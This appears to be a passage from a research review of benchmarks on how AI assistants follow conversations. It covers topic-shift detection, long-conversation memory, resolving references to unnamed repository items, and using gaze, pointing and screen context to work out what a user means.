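When the user changes the subject, messages about the old one usually stop being relevant. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect this. They joined the beginning of one conversation to the beginning of another, so that the first message after the join changed the topic. They counted every other message as a refinement of the current topic. For each message, the model had to write an answer, indicate whether the topic had changed and list the earlier messages that were still relevant. The correct list was empty when the topic had just changed.

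The tests used 625 joined conversations about Wikipedia topics and 330 made from casual chat between people playing characters. The table shows seven of the ten models. F1 combines the share of real topic changes that the model detected with the share of its reported changes that were real. A perfect score is 1. The over-carry rate is the share of topic changes at which the model still listed at least one old message as relevant.

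| Model | Wikipedia: F1 | Wikipedia: over-carry | Chat: F1 | Chat: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.4% | 0.71 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 44.6% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2% | 0.55 | 94.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 24.8% |

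GPT-4o mini was the best at spotting topic changes in the chat data, but it still listed old messages as relevant at every one of them. When Sinha and colleagues added cue phrases such as "switching gears", Llama's F1 on the chat data rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but its over-carry rate fell only to 92.7%. Most models were also worse at spotting topic changes that came later in the conversation.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them almost solved the Wikipedia version. The chat scores are harder to interpret because a message from another conversation may happen to fit the current one. In one case, the new topic begins with the speaker's parents asking about baked goods, which could come up in almost any chat.

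The test also doesn't cover returns to an earlier topic, like the programmer's, because each source conversation appears only once in a joined conversation. A model that discarded all earlier messages at each change of topic would have a perfect over-carry rate, but it couldn't tell what the programmer meant by "back to the import". The rate also doesn't show whether the old messages made the model's answers worse.

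### Long conversations

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, studied failures of a large Chinese chatbot and wrote 209 test conversations that reproduce them. The conversations are in Chinese and run for 12 to 76 turns, often with a lot of unrelated talk in between. Each ends with a request that the model can answer only by using what came before. There are six kinds:

- **Early remark.** The user mentions cat hair on the couch, and more than forty turns later asks for ten flowers for the home. The list must leave out lilies and other flowers that are poisonous to cats.
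- **Many instructions.** The user builds up dozens of rules for a recipe and then changes an ingredient, which affects several of them.
- **Latest values.** A monthly price goes from 99 to 79, then to 129, and back to 99, while the annual discount also changes. The model must give the final prices, including an annual price that depends on both.
- **Picking out items.** The user describes ten plants and asks for notes on some of them, such as the bamboo or ficus plants that are not by the pantry.
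- **Withholding action.** The user says what must happen before the assistant may take a step, and later asks for that step although the conditions are still unmet.
- **Distant reference.** The user asks a short question such as "Does it still go that way?" about something from much earlier, soon after mentioning something similar.

Ye and colleagues wrote a checklist of requirements for each conversation. The main score is the share of requirements the model met, weighted by importance. For early remarks, withheld actions and distant references, a decisive error such as choosing the wrong referent reduces the score to zero. The strict score counts only replies that met every requirement, much as joint goal accuracy counts only turns with every slot right.

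The table gives the percentages for the seven best of the 22 configurations and for the weakest. The last column is the strict score over all six kinds.

| Model | Early remark | Latest values | Picking out items | Withholding action | Distant reference | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2 | 84.9 | 90.7 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 39.9 |
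| Kimi K3 | 58.0 | 80.2 | 92.1 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8 | 83.7 | 87.9 | 62.4 | 56.2 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 53.8 | 87.7 | 59.9 | 76.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 83.4 | 92.0 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 90.7 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 34.4 | 19.6 | 44.4 | 56.2 | 20.8 | 11.8 |

Keeping values up to date and finding a distant referent seem to be separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.4% on the first and 49.9% on the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8% and 76.6%. Each score comes from only about 35 conversations, so small differences between models mean little, but these gaps are large.

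The scores do not measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates, partly because they were difficult for models. The team ran the tests between May and July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

Their separate study of real conversations gives a rough idea of which failures are common. They labelled 1,875 conversations that a filter had already selected as likely to contain problems. Of these, 1,354 had a serious problem, and in 643 of those the main problem was one of the six kinds. The most common was failing to follow accumulated instructions, followed by getting a reference wrong.

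### When the assistant's own replies mislead it

In most of these tests, each model wrote its own replies throughout the conversation, so its mistakes stayed in the transcript. To see how much this mattered, Ye and colleagues reran three kinds of conversation with different histories. The table shows the average scores of 17 models.

| Assistant replies in the transcript | Early remark | Latest values | Withholding action |
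|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 44.3% | 61.3% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.5's | 53.4% | 75.4% | 55.8% |
| None, only the user's messages | 41.2% | 75.1% | 57.3% |

Models tracked the latest values much better when they saw only the user's messages and not their own earlier replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 50.1% to 73.9%. The earlier replies often contained summaries with prices or dates that the user later changed, and the old figures made the current ones harder to identify.

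Good replies helped models use remarks from early in the conversation. GPT-5.5, for example, tended to turn a passing mention of a cat into an explicit point about pet-safe plants, which made the fact easier for a model to use later. Restating what one has understood is also one way people ground a remark. These results suggest that restating can help the model as well as the user, provided the assistant gets it right and updates it when the user changes something. The experiment used one run and one model as judge, so the exact figures are less certain than those in the main table.

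### Returning to something distant

In one of the distant-reference conversations, the user sets a rule that refund requests with evidence go to a dispute queue for manual review. The next dozen or so turns deal with other kinds of customer-service tickets. Near the end, the user introduces a ticket for resubmitting documents, which follows the ordinary route, and then asks, "Does it still go that way?" The expected answer is about the refund requests.

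Ye and colleagues describe the referents in this group as 20 or more turns back, but the conversations have only 18 to 21 turns, so many of the gaps must be shorter. The best model scored only 78.0%, at least partly because of the similar item nearby.

But some of the errors may be reasonable readings. A focus stack and a centering ranking would both favour the resubmission ticket, which the user has just mentioned, and the user gives no cue such as "back to refunds". The word "still" hints at a rule from earlier in the conversation, but a human colleague might well ask which ticket the user meant. Ye and colleagues removed candidates they judged ambiguous, yet it is difficult to tell whether the reference in this example is ambiguous or just hard.

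Voice assistants have the same task, but the user has no on-screen transcript to check. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice systems in ten conversations of 22 to 24 turns. It included 52 questions, called probes, whose answers depended on earlier turns. Of these, eight asked for a value that had changed, two asked which item the user had meant, and two asked who had said what.

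Gemini Live answered 46 of the 52 questions correctly, GPT-Live 44 and GPT-Realtime 35. A system that converted speech to text, sent it to GPT-4o mini and read the reply aloud answered 39 correctly. Three open models answered between 7 and 18 correctly out of 50 or 51. These totals cover eleven types of question, and He and colleagues do not give separate scores for changed values, references or speakers. In a category with two questions, a single mistake would lower a system's score from 100% to 50%. Some failures also had nothing to do with following the conversation, such as the 10 of GPT-Realtime's 17 failures in which it did not reply.

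In one of the larger groups, six questions asked the system why it had said something it had never said. The three commercial systems rejected the false claim in 15 of 18 cases, and the open models did so in 2 of 17. A system that accepts such a claim treats something it never said as common ground.

### Holding back until a condition is met

The 22 configurations in *Hy-MultiTurn* differed least on tasks that require withholding an action, with scores between 49.8% and 64.8%. In one conversation, the user works with batches of medicine and lists the only events that justify quarantining one, such as a signed order from the head of quality assurance. Later messages mention a temperature screenshot, an unsigned draft and a worried supervisor, none of which is on the list. The user then says that a manager wants an update showing the quarantine actions for each batch. The expected reply reports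 the facts and the unmet conditions, without a table of actions.

Letting models reason before answering raised overall scores by 7 to 14 points in the five model families where a comparison was possible, but helped least here. Changing the assistant's earlier replies also made little difference on average. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models usually had the information and produced the table anyway.

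The case is also difficult because the user's earlier rule forbids the actions, but their latest message asks for a table of them. A user can drop a rule they set, so the assistant has to judge whether the new request does that. The user had said that no formal trigger had occurred, which makes it more likely that the rule still applied.

### Remembering and grounding

In all three sets of tests, a model succeeds mainly by using what the transcript already contains. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) separated this from grounding when they audited 16 other benchmarks on eight qualities in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. On grounding, a benchmark scored 1 if the model had to use information from earlier turns, and 2 only if the test explicitly measured how the model established, maintained or repaired shared understanding.

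| Grounding score | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 2 | Rifts, Common Ground |
| 1 | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, CURATe, τ-bench |
| 0 | The other ten |

CURATe tests whether an assistant remembers safety-critical facts about the user, but it does not score how the assistant checks that it has understood them. Rifts scores whether the model's next reply makes the right grounding move, such as asking a clarifying question. In Common Ground, two partners work through a puzzle that they can solve only by agreeing on what they are referring to and correcting misunderstandings.

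The audit covers selected benchmarks, and some of the zeros are not criticisms, since a test of factual knowledge doesn't need to measure grounding. The distinction is still useful, and by the same standard the tests by Ye and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues would probably score 1. The voice tests come slightly closer to 2 because they include the six false claims and one question where the user corrects a real mistake.

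The ticket conversation would need different rules to measure grounding. Ye and colleagues supplied the assistant's earlier replies in the reference tests, so the model could not confirm anything before the last question, and the test ended with the model's answer. A fuller test would let the model respond with a clarifying question, such as "the refund requests or the resubmission?", and then score how it used the user's reply.

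## Finding files, tickets and other items the user has not named

In the tests described so far, the referent is somewhere in the transcript. Suppose instead that the programmer writes "apply the fix we discussed yesterday to `billing.py`". The discussion took place in the team's chat, and the fix is one of several thousand changes in the project's history. The assistant has to search for the fix before it can apply it.

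Requests that leave items unnamed become more common as assistants gain access to more material. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office and software work, notes that when an agent can reach an organisation's documents, emails and chats, a user may state only the goal. The agent then has to work out which items matter, such as the version of a workbook that a report depends on.

People can often fill in such gaps. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), people doing a time-critical task received alerts, some of which named a problem but not its exact location. Someone relying on the message alone would have chosen correctly 29.0% of the time, but participants' first click was right after 92.7% of these incomplete alerts. They already knew the situation, but an assistant asked about yesterday's fix has to learn it first.

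### The task

RepoRef, a benchmark from August 2026, tests this kind of search on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. An issue is a bug report or a request, a pull request proposes changes for others to review, and a commit is a saved set of changes.

The task has five parts:

- a conversation
- an anchor message within it, which contains the reference
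- a set of items outside the conversation, which the agent cannot see at the start
- tools for searching and opening those items
- one correct target, which is the item the speaker meant

The agent has to submit the target. RepoRef calls this conversational reference grounding, where "grounding" means reference resolution with a search added.

They built the test from public chats on Gitter, a service popular with open-source developers:

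1. They divided the chats into segments and looked for messages with a direct link to an issue, pull request or commit. The link supplied the correct answer.
2. They rewrote each message as lightly as possible, replacing the link with an indirect mention such as "the issue I opened".
3. They discarded segments in which the remaining conversation and the evidence on GitHub no longer identified the target.

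Language models helped with all three steps. The result was 400 segments, with targets in 92 repositories.

### One case from start to finish

In one segment, a developer who uses MonoGame, a framework for writing games, wishes its maths code were a separate project, because the developer's server has no screen but still has to load graphics libraries. Someone replies that there is already an issue about this. The developer looks at it and agrees that it would separate "all the platform independent stuff".

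The agent can tell from the reply that the target is an issue, that it is older than the message, and that it is probably in MonoGame's repository. The rest of the chat gives the topic. "Headless" or "platform independent" would be a better search than the more obvious "math separate project", which shares only the word "separate" with the issue's title, "Extract platform-agnostic classes from MG.Framework into separate assembly". However, "platform independent" appears in the chat only after the anchor message.

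A good search may also turn up issue #2500, an earlier discussion of the same idea. The agent has to open both and compare them with the chat to choose between them. The target proposes moving the maths classes into their own package for headless use, which matches both parts of the developer's wish, and says it restarts the discussion from #2500. RepoRef treats this as enough to identify the target. The best agent was right in 63.6% of cases with a close rival like this one.

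### Finding the target and choosing it

The best agent succeeded 67.0% of the time across all 400 cases. The table shows the seven stronger agents. All except Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran in the same loop, which alternated reasoning with up to ten tool calls.

| Agent | Correct | Target appeared during the search | Chosen once it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.00% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
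| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 63.25% | 72.0% | about 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.25% | 55.8% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.00% | 38.5% | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.00% | 45.0% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.25% | 49.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.00% | 53.8% | 80.9% |

Two weaker models scored 4.0% and 1.5%, largely because they could not use the tools. One made no tool call in about two-thirds of cases, and 73% of the other's calls failed.

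Between 70% and 92% of each stronger agent's failures happened because the target never appeared in its search. In the rest, the target appeared but the agent submitted something else.

More searching helps. On a subset of 280 cases, Gemini 3 Flash was right 23.2% of the time with one tool call, 63.9% with six and 73.9% with sixteen. Across the full set, it submitted links to items that did not exist in about 21% of cases when allowed one call, compared with 6.5% when allowed ten. However, in the cases it solved, Gemini made an average of 6.3 more calls than necessary, compared with 0.4 for Grok.

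In the table, Grok was right in 54% of cases, although the target appeared in only 38.5% of its searches. These figures imply that about 76 of its 216 correct answers named an item that it had neither opened nor seen in a list of results. It may have found the item's number in the text of another page, or learned it in training, since the repositories are public. An assistant working on a company's private files could not rely on having seen them in training.

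Other searches show a similar gap between finding an item and recognising it. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) includes 254 vague recollections of passages from US congressional hearings. The recollections leave out names, dates and the original wording. An agent using GPT-5.2 found the right passage among about 214,000 for only 18.5% of them. Given a pool of roughly 300 candidates that included the right passage, GPT-5.2 ranked it in the top ten for 95.7%.

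But *HippoCamp* (2026), which tested agents on personal file systems, found that the main difficulty came after retrieval, in telling pieces of evidence apart, connecting them to the right person or thing, and checking the answer. The results may differ because HippoCamp's agents had to reason over what they found in the files, while an agent looking for one ticket is nearly finished once it has the ticket.

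Some of the agents' wrong answers in RepoRef would have been easy to catch. In one segment, a developer asks whether to wait for feedback on a pull request they opened a few days earlier, and Gemini answered with one that the project had already accepted. For the six stronger agents that RepoRef checked, 28% to 45% of wrong answers conflicted with a cue such as the item's date, author, type or status. A program could use these cues to reject some wrong candidates, but passing the checks would not prove that a candidate was right.

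Every agent failed on 74 of the 400 cases (18.5%). RepoRef reports an inspection of 50 of these, in which the evidence supported the intended target every time. That rules out mislabelled answers in those 50, but a careful colleague might still get some of them wrong.

### Why commits are hardest

Most of the agents that did well overall did badly when the target was a commit. Gemini 3 Flash found 21.3% of the commits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 8.5%, and the best agent, Claude Code, found 46.8%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 47 such cases, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

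Commits can be hard to find from a user's description, partly because they contain little descriptive text. In one segment, developers notice an unexpected photo of food in their app and trace it to a line in a data file. Someone then says they have found the commit that added it. The commit's title is "Update sample track metadata", with no reference to food or a photo. To find this commit, an agent would have to list the commits that changed the file and open them until it found the one that added the image's address.

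*Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (Morgan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in matching issues to the commits that resolve them. The two often use different vocabulary, and the commit that most resembles an issue may have nothing to do with it. In three collections, over 97% of the correct commits fell within the year after someone opened the issue or the thirty days around its closing. Searching only within such windows gave better results than searching a project's entire history, so "yesterday" may be the most useful word in the programmer's request.

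Some of the low scores on commits may reflect poor search tools more than poor understanding. RepoRef's agents could search the text of issues, pull requests and code, but they could only list commits and open them one at a time. GitHub's own tools for AI agents now include a commit search, but it covers only commit messages on a project's default branch, usually its main line of development. The tool for opening a commit shows which files changed but leaves out the changed lines unless the agent asks for them.

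### What RepoRef leaves out

Every anchor message in RepoRef originally contained a link. Someone who pastes a link does not need to describe the item, even if the listener has never seen it, whereas someone who writes "the fix we discussed yesterday" expects those words to be enough. Removing the link can therefore leave less evidence of what was meant than the speaker would have given if there had been no link. It can also leave odd sentences, such as "Particularly described in a GitHub issue".

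RepoRef acknowledges that the two kinds of conversation may differ, but notes that it kept only cases in which the target could still be verified, and that colleagues with a shared history often communicate through sparse cues. The agents did not have that history. They were reading other people's conversations, so their scores may understate what an assistant could do after working with a team for months.

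Filtering out ambiguous cases removes those in which the best response is a question. RepoRef's agents could state whether their confidence was high, medium or low, but they could not ask the speaker anything. Deciding when to ask is a separate skill, and a score of 67% is little evidence of how well an agent does it. In the MonoGame case, a colleague who was unsure might have sent both issues.

### When the assistant never received the first mention

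RepoRef's agents had the conversation to work from, but an assistant that listens through a phone or smart glasses may record only its owner, to avoid recording people who have not agreed to it. If a friend says "Let's meet at Joe's Pizza" and the owner answers "Okay", the assistant receives only "Okay". If the owner then says "I'll see you there", the assistant lacks the antecedent of "there", which is "Joe's Pizza".

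The assistant could guess what the friend said. Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had Claude Sonnet 4 reconstruct one side of recorded video chats, turn by turn. Human judges saw each reconstruction beside the real turn and chose the one that fitted the conversation better. A clear majority preferred the model's version in 40% of cases and the real one in 11%. But GPT-4o rated the reconstructions only 1.6 out of 5 on average for closeness in meaning to the real turns. A guess can fit the conversation better than what the friend actually said, so its plausibility is poor evidence that the assistant has the right restaurant.

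Srivastava, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, proposed asking instead. Their system, CONCORD, recovers missing context in three steps:

1. It tries to resolve the owner's words from earlier turns and from the phone's location, Wi-Fi network and calendar.
2. It checks whether anything important is still missing, using a list of requirements. A medicine needs a name, a dose and a frequency, for example, and a place needs a specific building, floor or room.
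3. It asks the other person's assistant for the missing detail. That assistant decides whether to answer according to how sensitive the detail is and how close the two people seem to be. It would share moderately sensitive information with a partner, seek its owner's approval before telling a friend, and withhold it from a professional contact.

The table compares CONCORD with a language model given a plain prompt and with one prompted to reason and then review its own answer.

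| Measure | Plain prompt | Self-review | CONCORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found references that needed resolving | 28.4% | 35.5% | 78.3% |
| Similarity of its resolutions to the correct ones | 34.9% | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Detected missing details | 46.2% | 45.8% | 91.4% |
| Reported a gap where there was none | 22.8% | 19.5% | 6.8% |
| Shared details when appropriate | 56.3% | 12% | 86.0% |
| Withheld details when appropriate | 66.5% | 94% | 97.0% |

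CONCORD was much better at detecting that something was missing than at working out locally what a phrase referred to. Some of the low similarity comes from differences in wording, since "clinic hallway" and "north wing corridor" may refer to the same place.

A language model wrote the roughly 5,700 test dialogues and was instructed to include at least fifteen ambiguous references and eight important missing details in each, so they probably contain more gaps than ordinary conversation. Some of the expected answers also depend on information that a phone would not normally have. In one dialogue, a patient mentions having Advil in a bag, and the expected answer includes the tablet's strength, taken from an "object log". Srivastava and colleagues scored each step separately, so their results don't show how often the assistant would get through the whole exchange and learn about Joe's Pizza.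 The friend would also need a compatible assistant that had recorded the friend's side of the conversation.

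## Using gaze, pointing and screens to tell what the user is attending to

If someone in a shop looks at a tin of coffee and asks "what does this cost elsewhere?", a transcript records the question but not where they are looking, so "this" could refer to anything on the shelf. To identify the tin, an assistant needs a device that records where the person is looking or pointing, and software that turns the recording into input a model can process.

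| Signal | What the assistant's software records | What the model may receive | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | The direction of the eyes, many times a second | Marks on an image, a crop, coordinates or a list of objects | People look at many things they are not asking about |
| Pointing | An image of the hand, or the positions of its joints | The image, a box around the hand or extra tokens | The finger's line may pass several objects |
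| Shared screen and cursor | A video of the screen | The video, or still frames with times | The cursor stays wherever the user last left it |
| Selected text | The exact characters | The text, with its file and line numbers | The user may have selected it for another purpose |
| Open file | The file's name and contents | Text | The user may have opened it only to check something |

### From a glance to an answer

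*GazeVLM* shows how a gaze recording can become model input. Wang, Qi and Chen (2025), in *GazeVLM*, collected questions from a participant who wore an eye tracker in places such as museums and supermarkets. They processed each question in five steps:

1. They kept about one second of gaze, from the time when the participant was looking at the part of the scene that held the answer.
2. They projected the gaze points onto a photograph of the scene and blurred them into a heat map *G*, whose values add up to 1.
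3. They ranked the pixels from the highest value to the lowest and kept the smallest number *k* for which *G*(π<sub>1</sub>) + … + *G*(π<sub>*k*</sub>) ≥ ρ, where π<sub>1</sub> is the top pixel. With ρ = 0.5, these pixels hold half of the total gaze.
4. They cropped the photograph to a rectangle around those pixels.
5. They gave the model the crop and the question. In one version, they added a small copy of the whole photograph.

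The table gives the accuracy on 718 questions about 268 photographs.

| Model | Whole photograph, no gaze | Crop | Crop and small copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.5% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.6% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.8% | 83.7% | 84.0% |

The crop also cut the number of image tokens by 84%. At a crop size of ρ = 0.05, accuracy fell below 50% for all three models, presumably because the rectangle often missed part of the evidence.

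Many of these questions were clear without gaze, such as one asking which album was to the right of a Bruno Mars album, so the gain probably comes more from showing the model fine detail than from working out what the participant meant. Step 1 also relies on knowing which second of gaze goes with the answer, which a live assistant would have to work out.

Software can also describe gaze in words. *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention* (Wilson, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) used 93 existing recordings of people doing household tasks in camera glasses. The recordings included the position of every object, so software could name the object at each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second. Llama 3.2 90B received a video frame, a list of visible objects and the last few things the person had looked at, such as "Dinosaur, Dinosaur, Dinosaur,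 Frisbee". It had to choose what the person was looking at now.

The model was right in 10.3% of 919 frames without the gaze history and in 24.8% with six past fixations. With only one or a few fixations, it did slightly worse than simple rules that repeated an earlier object. On a second task, predicting which object the person was about to handle, its accuracy peaked at 49.5%. The model did not receive the current gaze point in either task, so the scores show what can be predicted from past gaze. An assistant that received the current point should do better.

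How much gaze helps depends partly on the tracker's accuracy. Wilson and colleagues treated each object as a circle covering *A* square degrees of the wearer's view. To place the gaze on the object, the tracker's error must be no more than the circle's radius, √(*A*/π) degrees. Objects that people fixated on had an average radius of 4.1 degrees, and all objects between one and two metres away averaged 3.3 degrees. A tracker with an error of 3 degrees would be unreliable for roughly half of the objects at that distance.

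### Looking and asking

Madinei, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested the use of gaze to resolve ambiguous questions. Ten participants each asked one question aloud about each of 50 photographs. For 40 of the photographs, the question had to fit more than one object, such as "Is that mug full?" when there were two mugs. After hearing the answer, participants clicked on the object they had meant.

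The model received the plain photograph and a copy with white crosses marking where the participant had looked, from one second before they started speaking to one second after. Accuracy on ambiguous questions was 35.2% without gaze and 77.2% with it. On unambiguous questions, it was 83.0% without gaze and 86.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a comparison of ten models, gaze raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by 12 to 33 points for nine of them and made little difference for the smallest, Qwen 2.5 VL 3B.

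Participants made about 40 fixations on each photograph in the ambiguous condition and took an average of 11.5 seconds to start their question. The fixations around the start of speech were the most useful, and marking every fixation gave worse answers. Even with the best timing, in 11.6% of the trials with gaze the model failed but answered correctly when given the participant's click instead. In one of these trials, the participant's gaze fell between two doors.

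These conditions were favourable. Participants rested their heads on a chinrest in front of a laboratory eye tracker and were instructed to ask about a specific object. The model was prompted to describe the object nearest the crosses. In ordinary use, someone may look at a clock while asking about the soup, and a model with that prompt would probably describe the clock.

Madinei and colleagues also compared ways of showing the model where the participant had looked. They scored how close the model's answers were in meaning to the correct ones, with 1 meaning identical.

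| How the model received the gaze | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Crosses on the image | 0.83 |
| Heat map over the image | 0.82 |
| Boxes around groups of fixations | 0.78 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.75 |
| Crop only | 0.70 |

Crops did worst in Madinei and colleagues' study but well in *GazeVLM*. Madinei and colleagues centred their crop on the median fixation, so it could cut off the object if the participant's gaze was slightly off, whereas the *GazeVLM* crop grew to fit the spread of the gaze. The assistant in *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) sends both a full frame with a red dot and a small crop around the dot.

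Long requests need finer timing, because "this" may come several seconds after the user starts speaking. *GazeSplat* (2026), a system for commanding a mobile robot, matches gaze to the time of each word. When a word refers to an object, the system searches the user's gaze from 2 seconds before the word to 0.6 seconds after it and picks the object the user looked at closest in time to the word. If no object qualifies, it leaves the reference unresolved.

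Gaze can also reach the right place without showing how much of it the user means. Zhang, Todi and colleagues (2026), in *Gazeify Then Voiceify*, had 23 participants select 36 objects each in a room furnished like a coffee shop. Participants looked at an object and pressed a button, and software outlined what it took to be the target. The outline was correct in 53% of the 828 trials. In the others, it covered:

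- background, such as the desk or wall (136 trials)
- a different object (107)
- only part of the target (91)
- the target and something else (58)

About 71% of the outlines therefore included at least part of the right object. But a gaze point on a bottle cap doesn't show whether the user means the cap or the bottle.

The system then described its selection aloud, for example as the cup to the left of a gold album. Clark and Schaefer would call this a demonstration, and it gave participants a chance to repair the error. They tried to correct the selection in 409 trials and ended with the right object in 239 of them (58%). In 62 of those 239 trials, the first selection had been right but the description had misled the participant. Overall, the counts imply that about 72% of trials ended with the right object. The descriptions added a delay, taking an average of 3.6 seconds each to generate.

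### Following a pointing finger

Pointing is usually more deliberate than gaze, which tends to wander. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) reports that pointing predicted the referent significantly more accurately than gaze in virtual-reality conversations. The system it describes therefore gives pointing priority.

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, often fail to identify what a person is pointing at. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* with questions about simulated scenes and about images from eight volunteers wearing smart glasses. People answered 95.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 62.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for random guessing. The models often chose an object that was close to the hand or visually striking instead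 of the one in line with the finger.

Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the real images from 58.1% to 72.0% by training it on simulated ones. Other teams give the model more information about the hand. In the *Beyond Language* (2026) task, the model receives a box around the hand and a vague phrase such as "this object". In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026), Choi, Miles and colleagues convert the 3D positions of points on the hand into extra tokens.

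Some of the difficulty is geometric. If the estimated direction of a finger is off by 5 degrees, it misses a target three metres away by about 26 centimetres. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't separate two objects in the same direction. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, notes this problem in a system that selects wireless devices with a nod or hand gesture.

### Screens, cursors and editors

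Software may already have a record of what each item on a screen is and where it is. In 2024, Apple researchers used this information in a system called ReALM, which rewrote the screen as text. It arranged the items from top to bottom and left to right, put those at about the same height on one line, and numbered the ones the user might mean. A language model could then identify the item meant in "call the bottom one" by choosing a number. The text preserved the rough layout but not the appearance of the items, and it did not show where the user was pointing.

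Some newer models can process screen recordings. For *Omni2Web*, Han, Xing and colleagues (2026) collected 918 recordings of people describing changes to a web page while pointing with the cursor. Each recording contained 10 to 20 requested edits, such as "move this below that". In one test, the model had to edit the page's code, and in another it had to write out each target and change as an explicit instruction.

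Some models received video with sound, while others, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, received silent video or still frames with a written transcript. The table shows five of the 17 models. The last column gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Edited the right target | Made the right change | Named the right targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2% | 40.5% | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 37.3% | 47.5 |
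| Claude Opus 5 | 54.1% | 38.9% | 48.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 42.5% | 29.9% | 34.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 20.8% | 11.9% | 50.0 |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus was the best at naming targets but made few of the edits. When Han and colleagues passed its instructions to a separate coding model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share of correct changes rose from 11.9% to 41.7%. DeepSeek reached 91.7% when given the correct instructions, so most of the remaining errors came from Qwen's instructions.

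For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best direct editor in Han and colleagues' tests, missing the target was at least as serious a problem as making the wrong change after finding it. The model received no credit for the target in about 41% of steps, though it may have skipped the edit in some of those. It found the target but made the wrong change in 16.7%. These figures cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the main bottleneck in direct editing is carrying out the change once the model has found the target.

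As with gaze, the model has to match "this" to what the user was indicating when they said it. Shifting the sound by five seconds lowered the score for written instructions (out of 100) by 11.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.7 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Adding timestamps to the frames and transcript raised it by 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.0 for Grok 4.6. The people in these recordings were deliberately pointing with the cursor, so real users may give weaker evidence of what they mean.

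A code editor can show what the user is referring to more exactly than a video can. If a programmer selects `shift_zone` and writes "fix this", the selection marks exactly which code they mean, and the assistant can receive it as text. The open file alone is weaker evidence because "this" could refer to many things in it.

Both can be out of date. Suppose the programmer selected `parse_date`, the first function in the assistant's list, to copy it, left it highlighted and then wrote "fix the second one". The assistant should probably ignore the selection and fix the second function in its list, since the request makes sense without the selection, whereas "fix this" would not.

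### Reading gaze from a camera

An assistant without an eye tracker could try to work out where someone is looking from a webcam or the camera in another person's glasses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, using 1,360 photographs of a man looking at one of two to four objects on a table. The table below covers the photographs in which he held his head however he liked. The human scores come from a separate pilot set of roughly equal difficulty.

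| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In other photographs, the man kept his head turned towards one object and moved only his eyes to another. GPT-5.2 chose the object his head faced more often than the one he was looking at. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this bias in every model in the main study. They think the training data are the most likely cause, because training GazeLLE on some of their photographs raised its accuracy in these mismatched cases from 16% to 34%.

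The test was deliberately hard, and the prompts told models to answer without writing out their reasoning. Head direction is also often a good clue in everyday scenes. But a user at a computer can look from one window to another without turning their head, so relying on head direction would be a serious problem for an assistant using a webcam.

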